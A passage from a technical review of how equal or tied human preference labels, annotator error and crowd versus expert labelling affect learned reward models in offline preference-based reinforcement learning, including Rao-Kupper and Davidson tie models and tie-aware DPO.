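Those two changes could easily be chance, since each is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. Dividing the standard deviations by the square root of eight gives a cautious estimate of the standard error, because they combine differences between seeds with differences between the 80 test episodes of each seed. By the same estimate, the fall of Preference Transformer on Hopper replay with reversed labels is about two standard errors, and DPPO's collapse on Hopper expert is about seven.

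A later version of *Similarity as Reward Alignment* gives further reason for caution. It omits the test without equal labels but adds tests with 10% and 40% of the strict labels reversed. Reversing 10% raised Preference Transformer's score on Hopper replay to 86.31, almost the same as removing the equal labels had. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so a 12-point gain on this dataset is weak evidence that a change to the labels improved the result. DPPO on Hopper expert scored 100.32 with 10% reversed, 28.92 with 20% and 55.11 with 40%. The drop at 20% is far too large to be variation between seeds, but it may be partly due to which 14 labels happened to be reversed.

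Scores for the same method also differ between research groups. With human labels on Hopper replay, Preference Transformer scored 84.54 in Kim and colleagues' experiments, 59.7 in An and colleagues' and 74.48 here. With scripted labels, it scored 94.19 in Kim and colleagues' experiments and 38.43 here.

The agent's score can also stay the same when the reward model gets worse. In the later version of *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, reversing 20% of the strict labels for Preference Transformer on Walker expert reduced the correlation between learned and true rewards from 0.50 to 0.11, while the agent's score stayed at about 109. The paper reports no correlations for the data with equal labels removed, so removing them may have changed the reward models in ways the scores do not show.

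The experiment shows no consistent benefit or harm to these methods from removing equal labels, though it could have missed an effect of several points. This fits the results in *B-Pref*, where a script that discarded poor pairs did about as well as one that called close pairs equal. The denoising version may also have been ignoring most equal labels already, and DPPO kept its automatic ties, so removing the labels may have changed little for either method.

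The scripted labels are a less useful comparison because the script differs from the human annotators both in never answering "equal" and in judging by the task's reward. Switching from human to scripted labels changed scores by up to 36 points, and some scores rose. The effect also depends on the method. On Walker expert, all four methods scored within a point of their human-label result when trained with scripted labels. But *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used Kim and colleagues' labels with a different method, reports 90.8 for human labels on that dataset and 108.1 for scripted ones.

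### Is 20% a realistic error rate?

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* argues that its error rates are realistic by citing a 25% disagreement figure from work on language models. Its two sources are AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, and a study of reward-model ensembles. Neither provides evidence about three-second robot videos, which differ from text in what annotators can miss and in how precisely instructions can define a good result.

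Two annotators can also disagree more often than either of them is wrong. By the same calculation as for the random answers in the 2017 study, two annotators who disagree on 25% of obvious pairs are each wrong on about 15% of them. An error rate of 20% would produce 32% disagreement, and 40% would produce 48%, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. These figures also assume that the annotators always pick a clip.

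The actual error rate in the robot datasets is unknown. It may be lower than in crowd-labelled text, since the annotators were experts who followed instructions they had written themselves. The reversed labels are in addition to any errors the annotators made.

The researchers also reversed labels at random, so labels on obvious pairs were as likely to be reversed as those on close pairs. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, and in these datasets they had already labelled many such pairs "equal". The test therefore puts errors on pairs that real annotators would rarely get wrong, and probably overstates the harm that the same number of human mistakes would do.

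### Removing the answer and removing the button

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* introduces the test by noting that some interfaces force labellers to choose while others let them express indifference. It argues that a good method should not be very sensitive to this difference. But deleting equal labels removes those comparisons from the data, as most programs do with "can't tell" answers, so it does not reproduce a forced choice.

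For Hopper replay, deleting the equal labels leaves 310 labels. Without the "equal" button, the annotators would have had to pick a clip for the other 190 pairs too, giving 500 strict labels. If they had guessed at random, about 95 of the additional labels would favour the worse clip, more than the 62 that the researchers reversed. If their guesses had been right 65% of the time, about 67 would be wrong and 123 right. Whether those labels would help or harm the agent depends on how accurate the guesses were and how much the clips really differed, and deleting the equal labels doesn't show either.

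The strict answers might also change if annotators could not choose "equal". Deleting the equal labels leaves the strict answers exactly as they were, but annotators without that easy option may watch more carefully, tire sooner or rely more on the tiebreaker. Annotators may also have labelled some pairs "equal" only because the option was available.

The experiment does help researchers who already have equal labels and must decide whether to keep or remove them. Either choice seems acceptable with these methods and datasets. To estimate the effect of forced choice from the same data, researchers could replace each equal label with a coin flip, which would show how much harm pure guessing does. Replacing it with the script's answer would give a more optimistic estimate, provided that the script judges behaviour by the same criteria as the annotators.

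Measuring the effect directly would require new labels. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to an interface with or without the "equal" button, show both groups the same pairs, and train agents on each group's answers. They could also have several people in each group label each pair, to test whether the button changes how often annotators contradict one another.

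## Uni-RLHF: crowd labels checked against experts

Kim and colleagues labelled their own robot videos because they expected crowd workers to be unreliable. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) instead hired about 100 workers with no research experience in robotics or reinforcement learning, and tried to make the labels reliable with written rules, worked examples and a check against expert answers.

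Workers labelled 2,000 pairs for a typical task. Clips of walking robots lasted four seconds. For each task, a worker read a description with rules for judging, then studied five pairs that the researchers had labelled, with a detailed explanation of each answer. The worker then watched new pairs and answered left, equal or right. The researchers, acting as the experts, labelled a small validation set and discarded crowd labels whose accuracy on it fell below a threshold, which the paper does not give. They also reviewed labels as they came in and rewrote the task description when they saw common mistakes.

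### Rules for answering "equal"

Under the general instructions, workers could answer "equal" if both videos "perform similarly" or if they couldn't decide. Comparisons had no "can't tell" button, so an "equal" answer could mean either.

In most robot tasks, workers could answer "equal" only if the task's other rules did not favour either clip. For Walker, they were to prefer a robot that walked normally over one that was about to fall, and then the robot that travelled further. In most of the Atari games, they were to prefer the clip with the better score, but had no guidance on clips in which nobody scored. They were asked to play each game for at least ten minutes first.

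In the driving tasks on straight roads, workers were to prefer a car that reached its destination or avoided a crash, then one that was more than 3 m/s faster, then one that stayed in the target lane. They could answer "equal" if the cars spent about as long in that lane and their average speeds differed by less than 0.2 m/s. If both cars stay in the lane and one is 1 m/s faster, neither car is preferable under these rules, but the speeds differ too much for "equal", so two careful workers could give different answers.

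The rules for turning left at a junction have no such gap. If the outcomes are the same, annotators should prefer the faster car, and they may answer "equal" only if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 m/s. That is about 2% of trained agents' speed in this task, so true ties should be rare. The researchers tested their workers on this task.

### What the 98% figure measures

Experts labelled 300 clips from the left-turn task. Five "crowdsourcing instances", presumably five workers or small groups, then labelled 100 clips each under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the task description. The second added the five examples, and the third added the filter. Agreement with the experts rose at each stage, to 98% in the third. If the same people went through all three conditions in order, practice may explain part of the rise, but the paper does not report whether they did.

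This figure compares workers with experts, whereas the AlignDiff figures for three annotators compare workers with one another. If two workers each match the experts on a share *a* of the same pairs, they must match each other on at least 2*a* − 1 of them. That minimum is 96% when *a* is 98%, and 70% when *a* is 85%. But agreement between workers does not guarantee agreement with experts, since the workers could all have overlooked the same rule.

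Filtering raises the figure partly by removing workers who agree less with the experts. If half the workers match the experts 96% of the time and the other half 80%, the average is 88%. Dropping the second half raises the average to 96%, although nobody has become more accurate. The remaining labels are better, which is a good reason to filter, but the result describes only the workers who passed, not crowd workers in general.

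Researchers can also overestimate accuracy if they measure it on the same pairs they used to filter workers. Suppose every worker is right 90% of the time and labels 20 test pairs, and the researchers keep only those with at least 19 correct answers. About 39% of the workers pass, with an average score of 97%, but they would still be right only 90% of the time on new pairs. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether they calculated the 98% on separate pairs.

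The researchers also do not report how they scored "equal" or how often workers chose it. If "equal" counted as an ordinary answer and the experts used it on 10% of pairs, the workers must have matched at least four fifths of those ties to reach 98% overall. If the researchers dropped pairs with an "equal" answer, the figure does not measure agreement on ties. In *AlignDiff*, which has some of the same authors, workers matched the simulator's measurements about 85% of the time with "equal" included and 97% to 98% without it. The driving result is closer to the figure without "equal", but clear rules and filtering could also explain the high agreement.

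Other measurements suggest that 98% is unusually high. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%. The 20% of labels reversed in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* falls within that range. The left-turn test covers one task with explicit rules, and judging whether a robot is "walking abnormally" leaves more room for error.

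### Agents trained on crowd and scripted labels

Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on the crowd's labels and on labels from a script that used the task's true reward. They then trained agents on existing recordings, with three runs per result. The table also gives results for agents trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | Task's own reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
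| **Atari, score** | | | |
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |
| **Driving, success rate** | | | |
| Straight road | 71% ± 3 | 55% ± 1 | 62% ± 3 |
| Left turn | 53% ± 3 | 52% ± 3 | 70% ± 3 |
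| Straight road, aggressive traffic | 85% ± 4 | 81% ± 3 | 80% ± 3 |

Crowd labels beat scripted ones in all five games, but the margins in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are far smaller than the variation between runs. The gain in Breakout is large. In the 2018 Atari study, human labels did clearly worse than scripted ones in Breakout, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy restart. An agent that learns only from recordings has less chance to discover such tricks, which may be why human labels worked better here.

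In driving, crowd labels did much better than the script on the left turn but slightly worse in aggressive traffic. They did worse than the task's own reward on both straight roads. They also did worse in locomotion. The next table averages results over nine datasets for the Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are algorithms for learning from recordings. The transformer reward model follows Kim and colleagues.

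| Algorithm | Task's own reward | Simple reward model, script / crowd | Transformer reward model, script / crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 82 | 74 / 73 | 70 / 69 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 / 50 | 52 / 56 |
| TD3BC | 76 | 75 / 52 | 63 / 72 |

Switching from scripted labels to crowd labels lowered the score most on recordings of a moderately skilled Walker. With TD3BC and the simple reward model, the score was 86 with scripted labels and 26 with crowd labels. With the transformer reward model, the same crowd labels gave a score of 84.

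These results are weak evidence of how accurate the labels are. On Hopper replay, IQL scored 87 with the simple reward model and 23 with the transformer, though both were trained on the same crowd labels. The scripted labels match the true reward by design, yet on Walker replay, with the simple reward model trained on them, IQL scored 69, TD3BC 83 and CQL −0.3. On the Walker dataset that includes expert behaviour, IQL scored between 109 and 112 whatever the source of its reward, so bad labels could have gone unnoticed.

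Labelling pairs on which several reward models disagreed, rather than random pairs, also raised the agent's score. In a separate experiment on Hopper replay with 100 new crowd labels, the agent scored 63 with those pairs and 43 with random ones.

Crowd labels can also produce a better agent because they depart from the task's reward. In one left-turn example, the agent trained on that reward ran into a slow car ahead, while the agent trained on crowd labels waited. Counting every disagreement with the scripted labels, which follow the task's reward, as an error would penalise crowd labels that may have taught the agent to wait. Later work such as *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reuses the crowd and scripted labels to compare reward models. This is reasonable, but better scores would not show that the labels are accurate.

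### Equal by one standard but not by another

A worker who departs from the experts' answers may be careless or may be judging by a different standard. Knox and colleagues showed how two consistent standards can disagree even about which pairs are ties. Their measure of regret, for tasks without chance events, is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

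where V\* is the most reward that the agent could still earn from a given position. Regret is zero if every move was the best available.

In the earlier grid world, each step costs 1 point. If the goal is five steps away, a clip of two steps towards it leaves three to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip of two steps away from it leaves seven to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, but under the Bradley-Terry formula someone who judges by regret would choose the first clip 98% of the time.

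The reverse can also happen. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used, arriving earns 50 points and each ordinary step loses 1. A van that takes two steps and then arrives scores 48 in its clip. One that takes three equally good steps but is still on its way scores −3. Both drove perfectly, so they tie on regret, although the first scored 51 points more.

| Pair | By summed reward | By regret |
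|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal, two steps away | −2 and −2, equal | 0 and 4, first is better |
| Perfect driving that arrives, perfect driving still on its way | 48 and −3, first is better | 0 and 0, equal |

Two people who applied these standards without error would disagree on both pairs, and in each case one of them would answer "equal". Participants could give that answer because the interface had a "same" button, and the researchers kept those answers.

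People's answers fell between the two standards. When Knox and colleagues let a model learn how much weight to give each part of the formula, the value of the end position counted almost as much as the summed reward, but the value of the start counted only about half as much. This mixed model fit the answers better, with a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as in the 2017 study, did not improve any of the three models. For these participants, who had passed a comprehension check, describing the standard more accurately helped more than allowing for random answers.

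The 1,812 answers cover 1,245 different pairs, so some pairs have more than one answer. Researchers could use the repeated pairs to test whether people disagree more often where the two standards conflict.

What people are shown or taught can change which standard they use. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants the summed reward of each clip and others its regret, without telling them to use it. Each group's answers moved towards the measure it was shown. Teaching people to calculate one of the two measures also moved their answers towards it. In a different game, those taught summed reward still followed it more closely than untrained people did, but those taught regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning both regret and a new game tired them out.

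The examples in *Uni-RLHF* may have worked in the same way. Workers who read the experts' reasoning on five pairs could have made fewer mistakes, adopted the experts' priorities, or both. Either change would bring their answers closer to the experts', but only the first would mean they saw the clips more accurately. The filter is ambiguous in the same way, since it removes workers who consistently prefer cautious driving as well as those who aren't paying attention.

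Written rules can also impose a questionable standard. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car does better by summed reward, and the second by regret. Similarly, if a clip ended just before a crash, the left-turn rules would favour the faster car, and a worker who preferred the braking car would count as wrong.

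### Combining several people's votes

If several people label each pair, a program can combine their answers before training. The simplest method is a majority vote, which treats everyone as equally reliable. *Uni-RLHF* in effect gives each label a weight of one or zero, depending on the expert check. Chhan and colleagues instead estimate each person's weight from the crowd's own answers, using a method called the Spectral Meta-Learner:

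$$\hat y = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i v_i f_i\right)$$

Here f is +1 if annotator i prefers clip 1 and −1 if they prefer clip 2, and v is that annotator's weight. The weights are the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which measures how annotators' answers vary together across many pairs. If people make mistakes independently, accurate annotators agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones, so these covariances show who is reliable without expert labels. In the simplest case, the weight is proportional to 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the annotator's accuracy.

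Suppose two annotators are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Their votes are weighted in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2. If the two accurate annotators choose clip 1 and the other three choose clip 2, clip 2 wins the majority vote, but clip 1 wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.6. Over many pairs, the majority vote would be right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for either of the two accurate annotators alone and 93% for the weighted vote.

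Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points, and its advantage grew when annotators differed more in reliability. The trained agents also did better in a crowd of 15 where the labels improved by about 4 points, but they differed little where the two methods produced similar labels.

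The method needs many labels because every annotator must judge every pair. With the same number of labels, fifteen people could cover fifteen times as many pairs once each, but the experiments do not compare these options. The simulated annotators also could not answer "equal". The formula could count "equal" as zero, but that would treat it as an abstention rather than as evidence that the clips are similar.

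Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, handle inconsistent labels without a vote. They simulated 100 annotators with different error rates and equality thresholds, and picked one at random to provide each label. Their method limits how much the reward model's internal representation can vary, then averages several models, weighted by confidence. They report that this restored most of the performance that PEBBLE lost when its labels came from such a crowd. The method requires fewer answers per pair than voting, but it cannot show which annotators disagreed or why.

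### When a minority is consistent

Chhan and colleagues also simulated 15 people judging a hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly, and four wanted it to jump high. A majority vote would overrule the four, but their answers had a pattern. On 100 pairs from an early agent, the estimated weights split the crowd into its two groups, with the dividing line near zero. The weights are useful for finding the minority, but a single combined label does not represent its wishes, because a negative weight turns a vote for one clip into a vote for the other.

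The split disappeared when the clips came from a later agent. By then, robots that moved faster also tended to jump higher, so both groups preferred the same clips even though their standards had not changed. People with different standards can therefore show high agreement if those standards favour the same clip in each chosen pair. Low agreement can also result from the choice of pairs, when the two clips are close.

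In a larger simulated crowd, made up of one group of 110 and another of 40, a program identified the two groups from the early clips and combined each group's votes separately. The labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and almost never for the majority. A researcher could then train two reward models or decide openly how to balance the two aims. The tests involved no real people, whose standards are unlikely to divide so cleanly.

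Separating groups requires a record of who gave each answer. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) simulates annotators whose rewards have a shared part and a part specific to one goal. It groups labels given under the same reward into sets, even though the reward is hidden. A dataset that stores only a combined label for each pair loses this information. Researchers still differ on how to treat disagreement between annotators. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, presents combining labels as a way to "denoise" feedback, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists whether disagreement is noise or a signal as an open question.

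### A 3-to-2 vote and five equal answers

A soft label stores the shares of the vote instead of the winner. Three votes for clip 1 and two for clip 2 become (0.6, 0.4), and an "equal" counts as half a vote for each. The table compares soft labels with majority votes for five annotators. The fourth column shows the difference in total reward between the clips at which training on the soft label stops widening the gap. The last column shows how many of the ten pairs of annotators gave the same answer.

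| Five answers | Majority label | Soft label | Target gap | Matching pairs of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for clip 1, 2 for clip 2 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.41 | 4 of 10 |
| 5 equal | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 1 for clip 1, 4 equal | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.41 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 for clip 1, 2 equal | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.39 | 4 of 10 |
| 2 for each clip, 1 equal | No majority | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2 of 10 |

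With a majority label, a 3-to-2 vote trains the reward model exactly as a unanimous one would, and training keeps pushing the rewards of the two behaviours further apart. With a soft label, the same vote trains the model towards only a small gap between the rewards, and five answers of "equal" train it towards no gap.

A 3-to-2 vote is also weak evidence about what people in general prefer. Five coin flips split that way 62% of the time, and even if 70% of people preferred clip 1, five of them would split 3 to 2 in one direction or the other 44% of the time. Five equal answers are much more informative. Five people would all answer "Can't decide" only 8% of the time if each did so at the 60% rate seen on the closest pairs in the four-legged robot experiment. Each person would need at least an 87% chance of answering "equal" before all five were more likely than not to do so.

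Soft labels still discard part of the difference. A 3-to-2 vote and a vote of one for clip 1 with four "equal" both become (0.6, 0.4), although annotators contradicted each other only in the first case. The first vote may reflect a conflict of standards that more annotators would not resolve. In the second, the clips are probably close and one person noticed a difference or guessed. Researchers who want to know which pairs are contested need to keep the individual answers.

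Contested pairs can also be useful for training, though the evidence comes from text. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used comparisons of written summaries from an earlier project. Its annotators agreed 72% of the time, but they split 11 to 11 on one pair and 22 to 0 on another. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons with high, low, mixed or randomly sampled agreement. When tested on 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least. They suggest that a model benefits from both easy and difficult examples. That would be a reason to keep some contested pairs of video clips, but the study did not test equal labels or distinguish disagreement caused by guessing from disagreement caused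 by different standards.

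## Reward models that give ties their own probability

A tie-aware model keeps information that a soft label loses, because it predicts three outcomes: clip A is better, clip B is better, or the two are equal. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) proposed the two best-known versions. Both extend the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number, which sets how readily people answer "equal". But the two versions are based on different ideas of what a tie is, and fitting them to the same answers can lead to different conclusions.

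### Rao-Kupper: a difference too small to notice

Let d be the total reward of clip A minus that of clip B. Suppose an annotator perceives d with random noise and picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge whose senses are not sharp enough will have no real preference when the difference is small, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They therefore added a threshold, α. The annotator picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and answers "equal" in between:

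$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha-d}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha+d}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

With θ = e^α, the last term also equals (θ² − 1) × P(A) × P(B). Two equally good clips tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one half when θ is 3. When θ is 1, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Because of the noise, ties become rarer gradually as the gap grows, instead of stopping abruptly as they do with the *B-Pref* script.

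### Davidson: a tie between two close chances

Davidson imposed two requirements on the probabilities and made no assumption about perception. The first, which comes from Luce's choice axiom, is that the odds of A against B depend only on the two clips, so P(A)/P(B) = e^d whatever the share of ties. The second is that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, √(P(A) × P(B)), which is large when both clips have a fair chance of winning and small when one has almost none.

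The formula follows in two steps. The first requirement holds if P(A) = k·e^(d/2) and P(B) = k·e^(−d/2) for some k. Their geometric mean is k, so the probability of a tie is νk, where ν is the constant of proportionality. The three probabilities must sum to one, which fixes k:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}$$

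In Davidson's model, equally good clips tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), which is one half when ν is 2. With that value, the probability of a tie falls more slowly as the gap between the clips grows than it does in Rao and Kupper's model. At a gap of 1 point, Davidson's model predicts 47% ties and Rao and Kupper's predicts 42%. At a gap of 4 points, the figures are 21% and 5%.

### The training loss

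The loss is the usual one, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each answer:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{A better}} \log P(A) \; - \sum_{\text{B better}} \log P(B) \; - \sum_{\text{equal}} \log P(\text{equal})$$

In Davidson's model, log P(equal) is ½ log P(A) + ½ log P(B) plus a constant, so a tie still counts as half a vote for each clip. The only difference is that the probabilities now leave room for ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, log P(equal) is log P(A) + log P(B) plus a constant, so a tie counts as a full vote for each clip.

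The table compares how strongly a label changes the gap between two totals when equally good clips tie half the time. A minus sign means the gap shrinks.

| Label and current gap | Bradley-Terry, ties as 0.5 | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, gap of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal, gap of 1 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| Equal, gap of 4 | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.38 |
| Vote for the leading clip, gap of 1 | +0.27 | +0.52 | +0.38 |
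| Vote for the leading clip, gap of 4 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.12 |

Strict votes count for more in both tie-aware models, because an annotator who picked a clip when "equal" was available has given stronger evidence than one who had to pick.

### One pair, 100 answers

Suppose 100 people compare the same two clips. 25 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 60 answer "equal".

A target of 0.5 counts each tie as half a vote for each clip, so A has 55 votes and B has 45. The estimated gap is log(55/45), or 0.20. Dropping the ties gives log(25/15), or 0.51. Davidson's model also gives 0.51, because its odds of A against B must match the strict answers, and ν = 3.10 accounts for the ties. For Rao-Kupper, P(A) = 0.25 requires d − α = −1.10 and P(B) = 0.15 requires −d − α = −1.73, so α = 1.42 and d = 0.32.

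The estimates differ because each implies a different set of choices by the 60 people who answered "equal" if they had to choose. The table shows the choices implied by each estimate.

| Method | Estimated gap | The 60 would split (A to B) | Forced choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties as 0.5 | 0.20 | 30 to 30 | 55% |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.32 | 32.9 to 27.1 | 57.9% |
| Ties dropped | 0.51 | 37.5 to 22.5 | 62.5% |
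| Davidson | 0.51 | 37.5 to 22.5 | 62.5% |

A target of 0.5 for ties fits annotators who would flip a coin if the tie button were removed. Under the Rao-Kupper model, annotators who call a tie have a slight preference that falls below a threshold. Without the button they would follow that preference, so about 55% of them would pick A. Under the Davidson model, if the choice axiom still holds without the button, they would split between A and B in the same proportion as the annotators who had already chosen.

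All four methods rank A above B, and multiplying every reward by the same number would not change what the agent should do. But the methods' results differ most where ties are common, so the choice of method changes how much a close pair matters relative to a clear one.

The 100 answers can't show which model is right. Both tie-aware models have two adjustable numbers and reproduce the three counts exactly. Answers on many pairs would help, but mainly if some of the pairs are very lopsided:

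| Answers for A against B | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 31% | 37% |
| 100 to 1 | 7% | 17% |

(Both models have equally good clips tie half the time.)

Ratios of 100 to 1 are rare with real annotators. If one person in twenty presses the wrong key, no pair can have a ratio above 19 to 1. A more direct test is to ask everyone who answers "equal" which clip they would pick if they had to. In the example, the models predict that 50%, 55% or 62.5% of them would pick A. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference, distinguishing 50% from 62.5% takes about 125 of these forced choices, and distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 850.

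### Do undecided people guess better than chance?

Whether forced choice distorts the learned reward depends on how people answer when they can't declare a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* proves that it does if people follow the Rao-Kupper model when ties are allowed and, when they are not, flip a coin on the pairs they would have called tied. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the forced answers then underestimates every gap, by up to log((1 + θ²)/2θ). With θ = 5, a true gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.056 (a 44% loss) and a gap of 5 shrinks to 4.06 (a 19% loss). The Rao-Kupper model assumes that people have a faint preference even in pairs they call tied. If they followed that preference instead of flipping a coin, their forced answers would fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there would be no distortion.

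Psychologists who study perception have long argued about whether to let people answer that they are undecided. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in the nineteenth century, allowed this answer when people compared two stimuli. He suggested counting it as half right and half wrong, the convention that reward learning later adopted. Forced choice replaced this format when signal detection theory arrived, which assumes that people can always tell which of two impressions is stronger.

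García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue for bringing back the third answer. Their model resembles Rao-Kupper, but its noise is normally distributed and its undecided zone need not be centred on zero. In their model, a person in that zone who is forced to choose guesses, possibly favouring one position. In clip comparisons, randomising the sides would stop a habit of pressing "left" from favouring one agent, but the guesses would still add noise.

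The simulation covered 2,000 sets of observers, with 40 trials at each of 11 stimulus levels in each order of presentation. The three-answer format recovered the observers' true sensitivity more accurately than forced choice did. The simulated observers were designed to guess at random, so the result shows what would follow if people guessed but is no evidence that they do.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found that models in which observers are sometimes undecided and models in which they never are fit real forced-choice answers almost equally well. In one experiment, two people compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines, which look different even when they are equal. The three-answer data clearly ruled out a model in which orientation has no effect. The forced-choice data ruled it out only if the observers were assumed never to be undecided. By the same logic, forced-choice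 labels on robot videos would not show how many were guesses.

There is also evidence against the undecided zone. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted models with and without a guessing zone to 19 sets of forced-choice answers in which observers had a significant response bias. The signal-detection model, which has no guessing zone, scored better in 18 of them, and in all 19 when the zone had to be symmetric. The scores used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and the indecision model had more parameters. It may therefore have scored worse because observers don't guess, or because forced-choice answers hold too little information to justify the extra parameters.

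A plateau in accuracy would be a more visible sign of guessing. *Stuck on a Plateau?* explains that when people judge which of two signals came first, the indecision model predicts that accuracy stays at chance until the signals are far enough apart in time. But a rival account of attention also produces plateaus, and the plateau is distinct only if the undecided zone is wide compared with the noise. With the Rao-Kupper values from the 100 answers above, random guessing would only make the accuracy curve 37% less steep at its centre, and poorer eyesight could equally well cause that.

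This doesn't establish how people compare videos of agents. If they answered "equal" because the agents' different merits balanced out, asking them to guess might reveal which merit matters more to them, rather than a hunch about which agent did better.

### Tests on text

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* first tested its theory on simulated rewards. It generated answers from the Rao-Kupper model, resolved ties at random for the Bradley-Terry model, and trained the same network with each loss. The average error in the reward gaps was 0.021 smaller with the tie-aware loss when θ was 2, and 0.035 smaller when θ was 10. Resolving ties at random gives the same average gradient as the usual target of 0.5, so this indirectly compares the tie-aware loss with that convention. But the tie-aware model had an advantage because the data came from the Rao-Kupper model it assumes.

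The next experiment applied a correction for the predicted shrinkage to a large set of chatbot comparisons without ties. With θ = 5, a very small language model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 53% to 60%. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 56% and 54% of the cases they decided. The theory doesn't directly predict the gain in accuracy, because shrinking a gap never reverses it. The correction may have helped simply by requiring a larger margin between the better and the worse answer.

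For the last experiment, two language models, Llama and Qwen, labelled ties in the same data, which has over 160,000 pairs. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553, so their thresholds for a tie were very different. The researchers then compared a tie-aware version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the ordinary version. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than a reference model, usually the model before training.

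The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties in the training set grew, and it did best when every pair was a tie. That last result is weak evidence about what a model can learn from ties. Every implied gap is zero before training, which already matches an equal label, so training only on ties does not push the model to change. The result suggests that leaving a language model alone was better than training it to prefer one of two near-identical answers.

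Chen and colleagues ran more informative experiments on translation and summarisation, using automatic scores rather than human judgements to identify ties. For Chinese-to-English translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they treated the pair with the smallest gap under an earlier DPO model as the tie.

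Adding the tied pairs, with the slightly better text as the winner, made the results worse under ordinary DPO, but adding them under either tie-aware loss did not. The tie-aware models performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

The learned gaps on unseen translations show the mechanism. The table gives results at the weakest of three settings for keeping the model near its reference.

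| Training | Average gap on clear pairs | Spread of gaps on tied pairs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, ties given a winner | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 |

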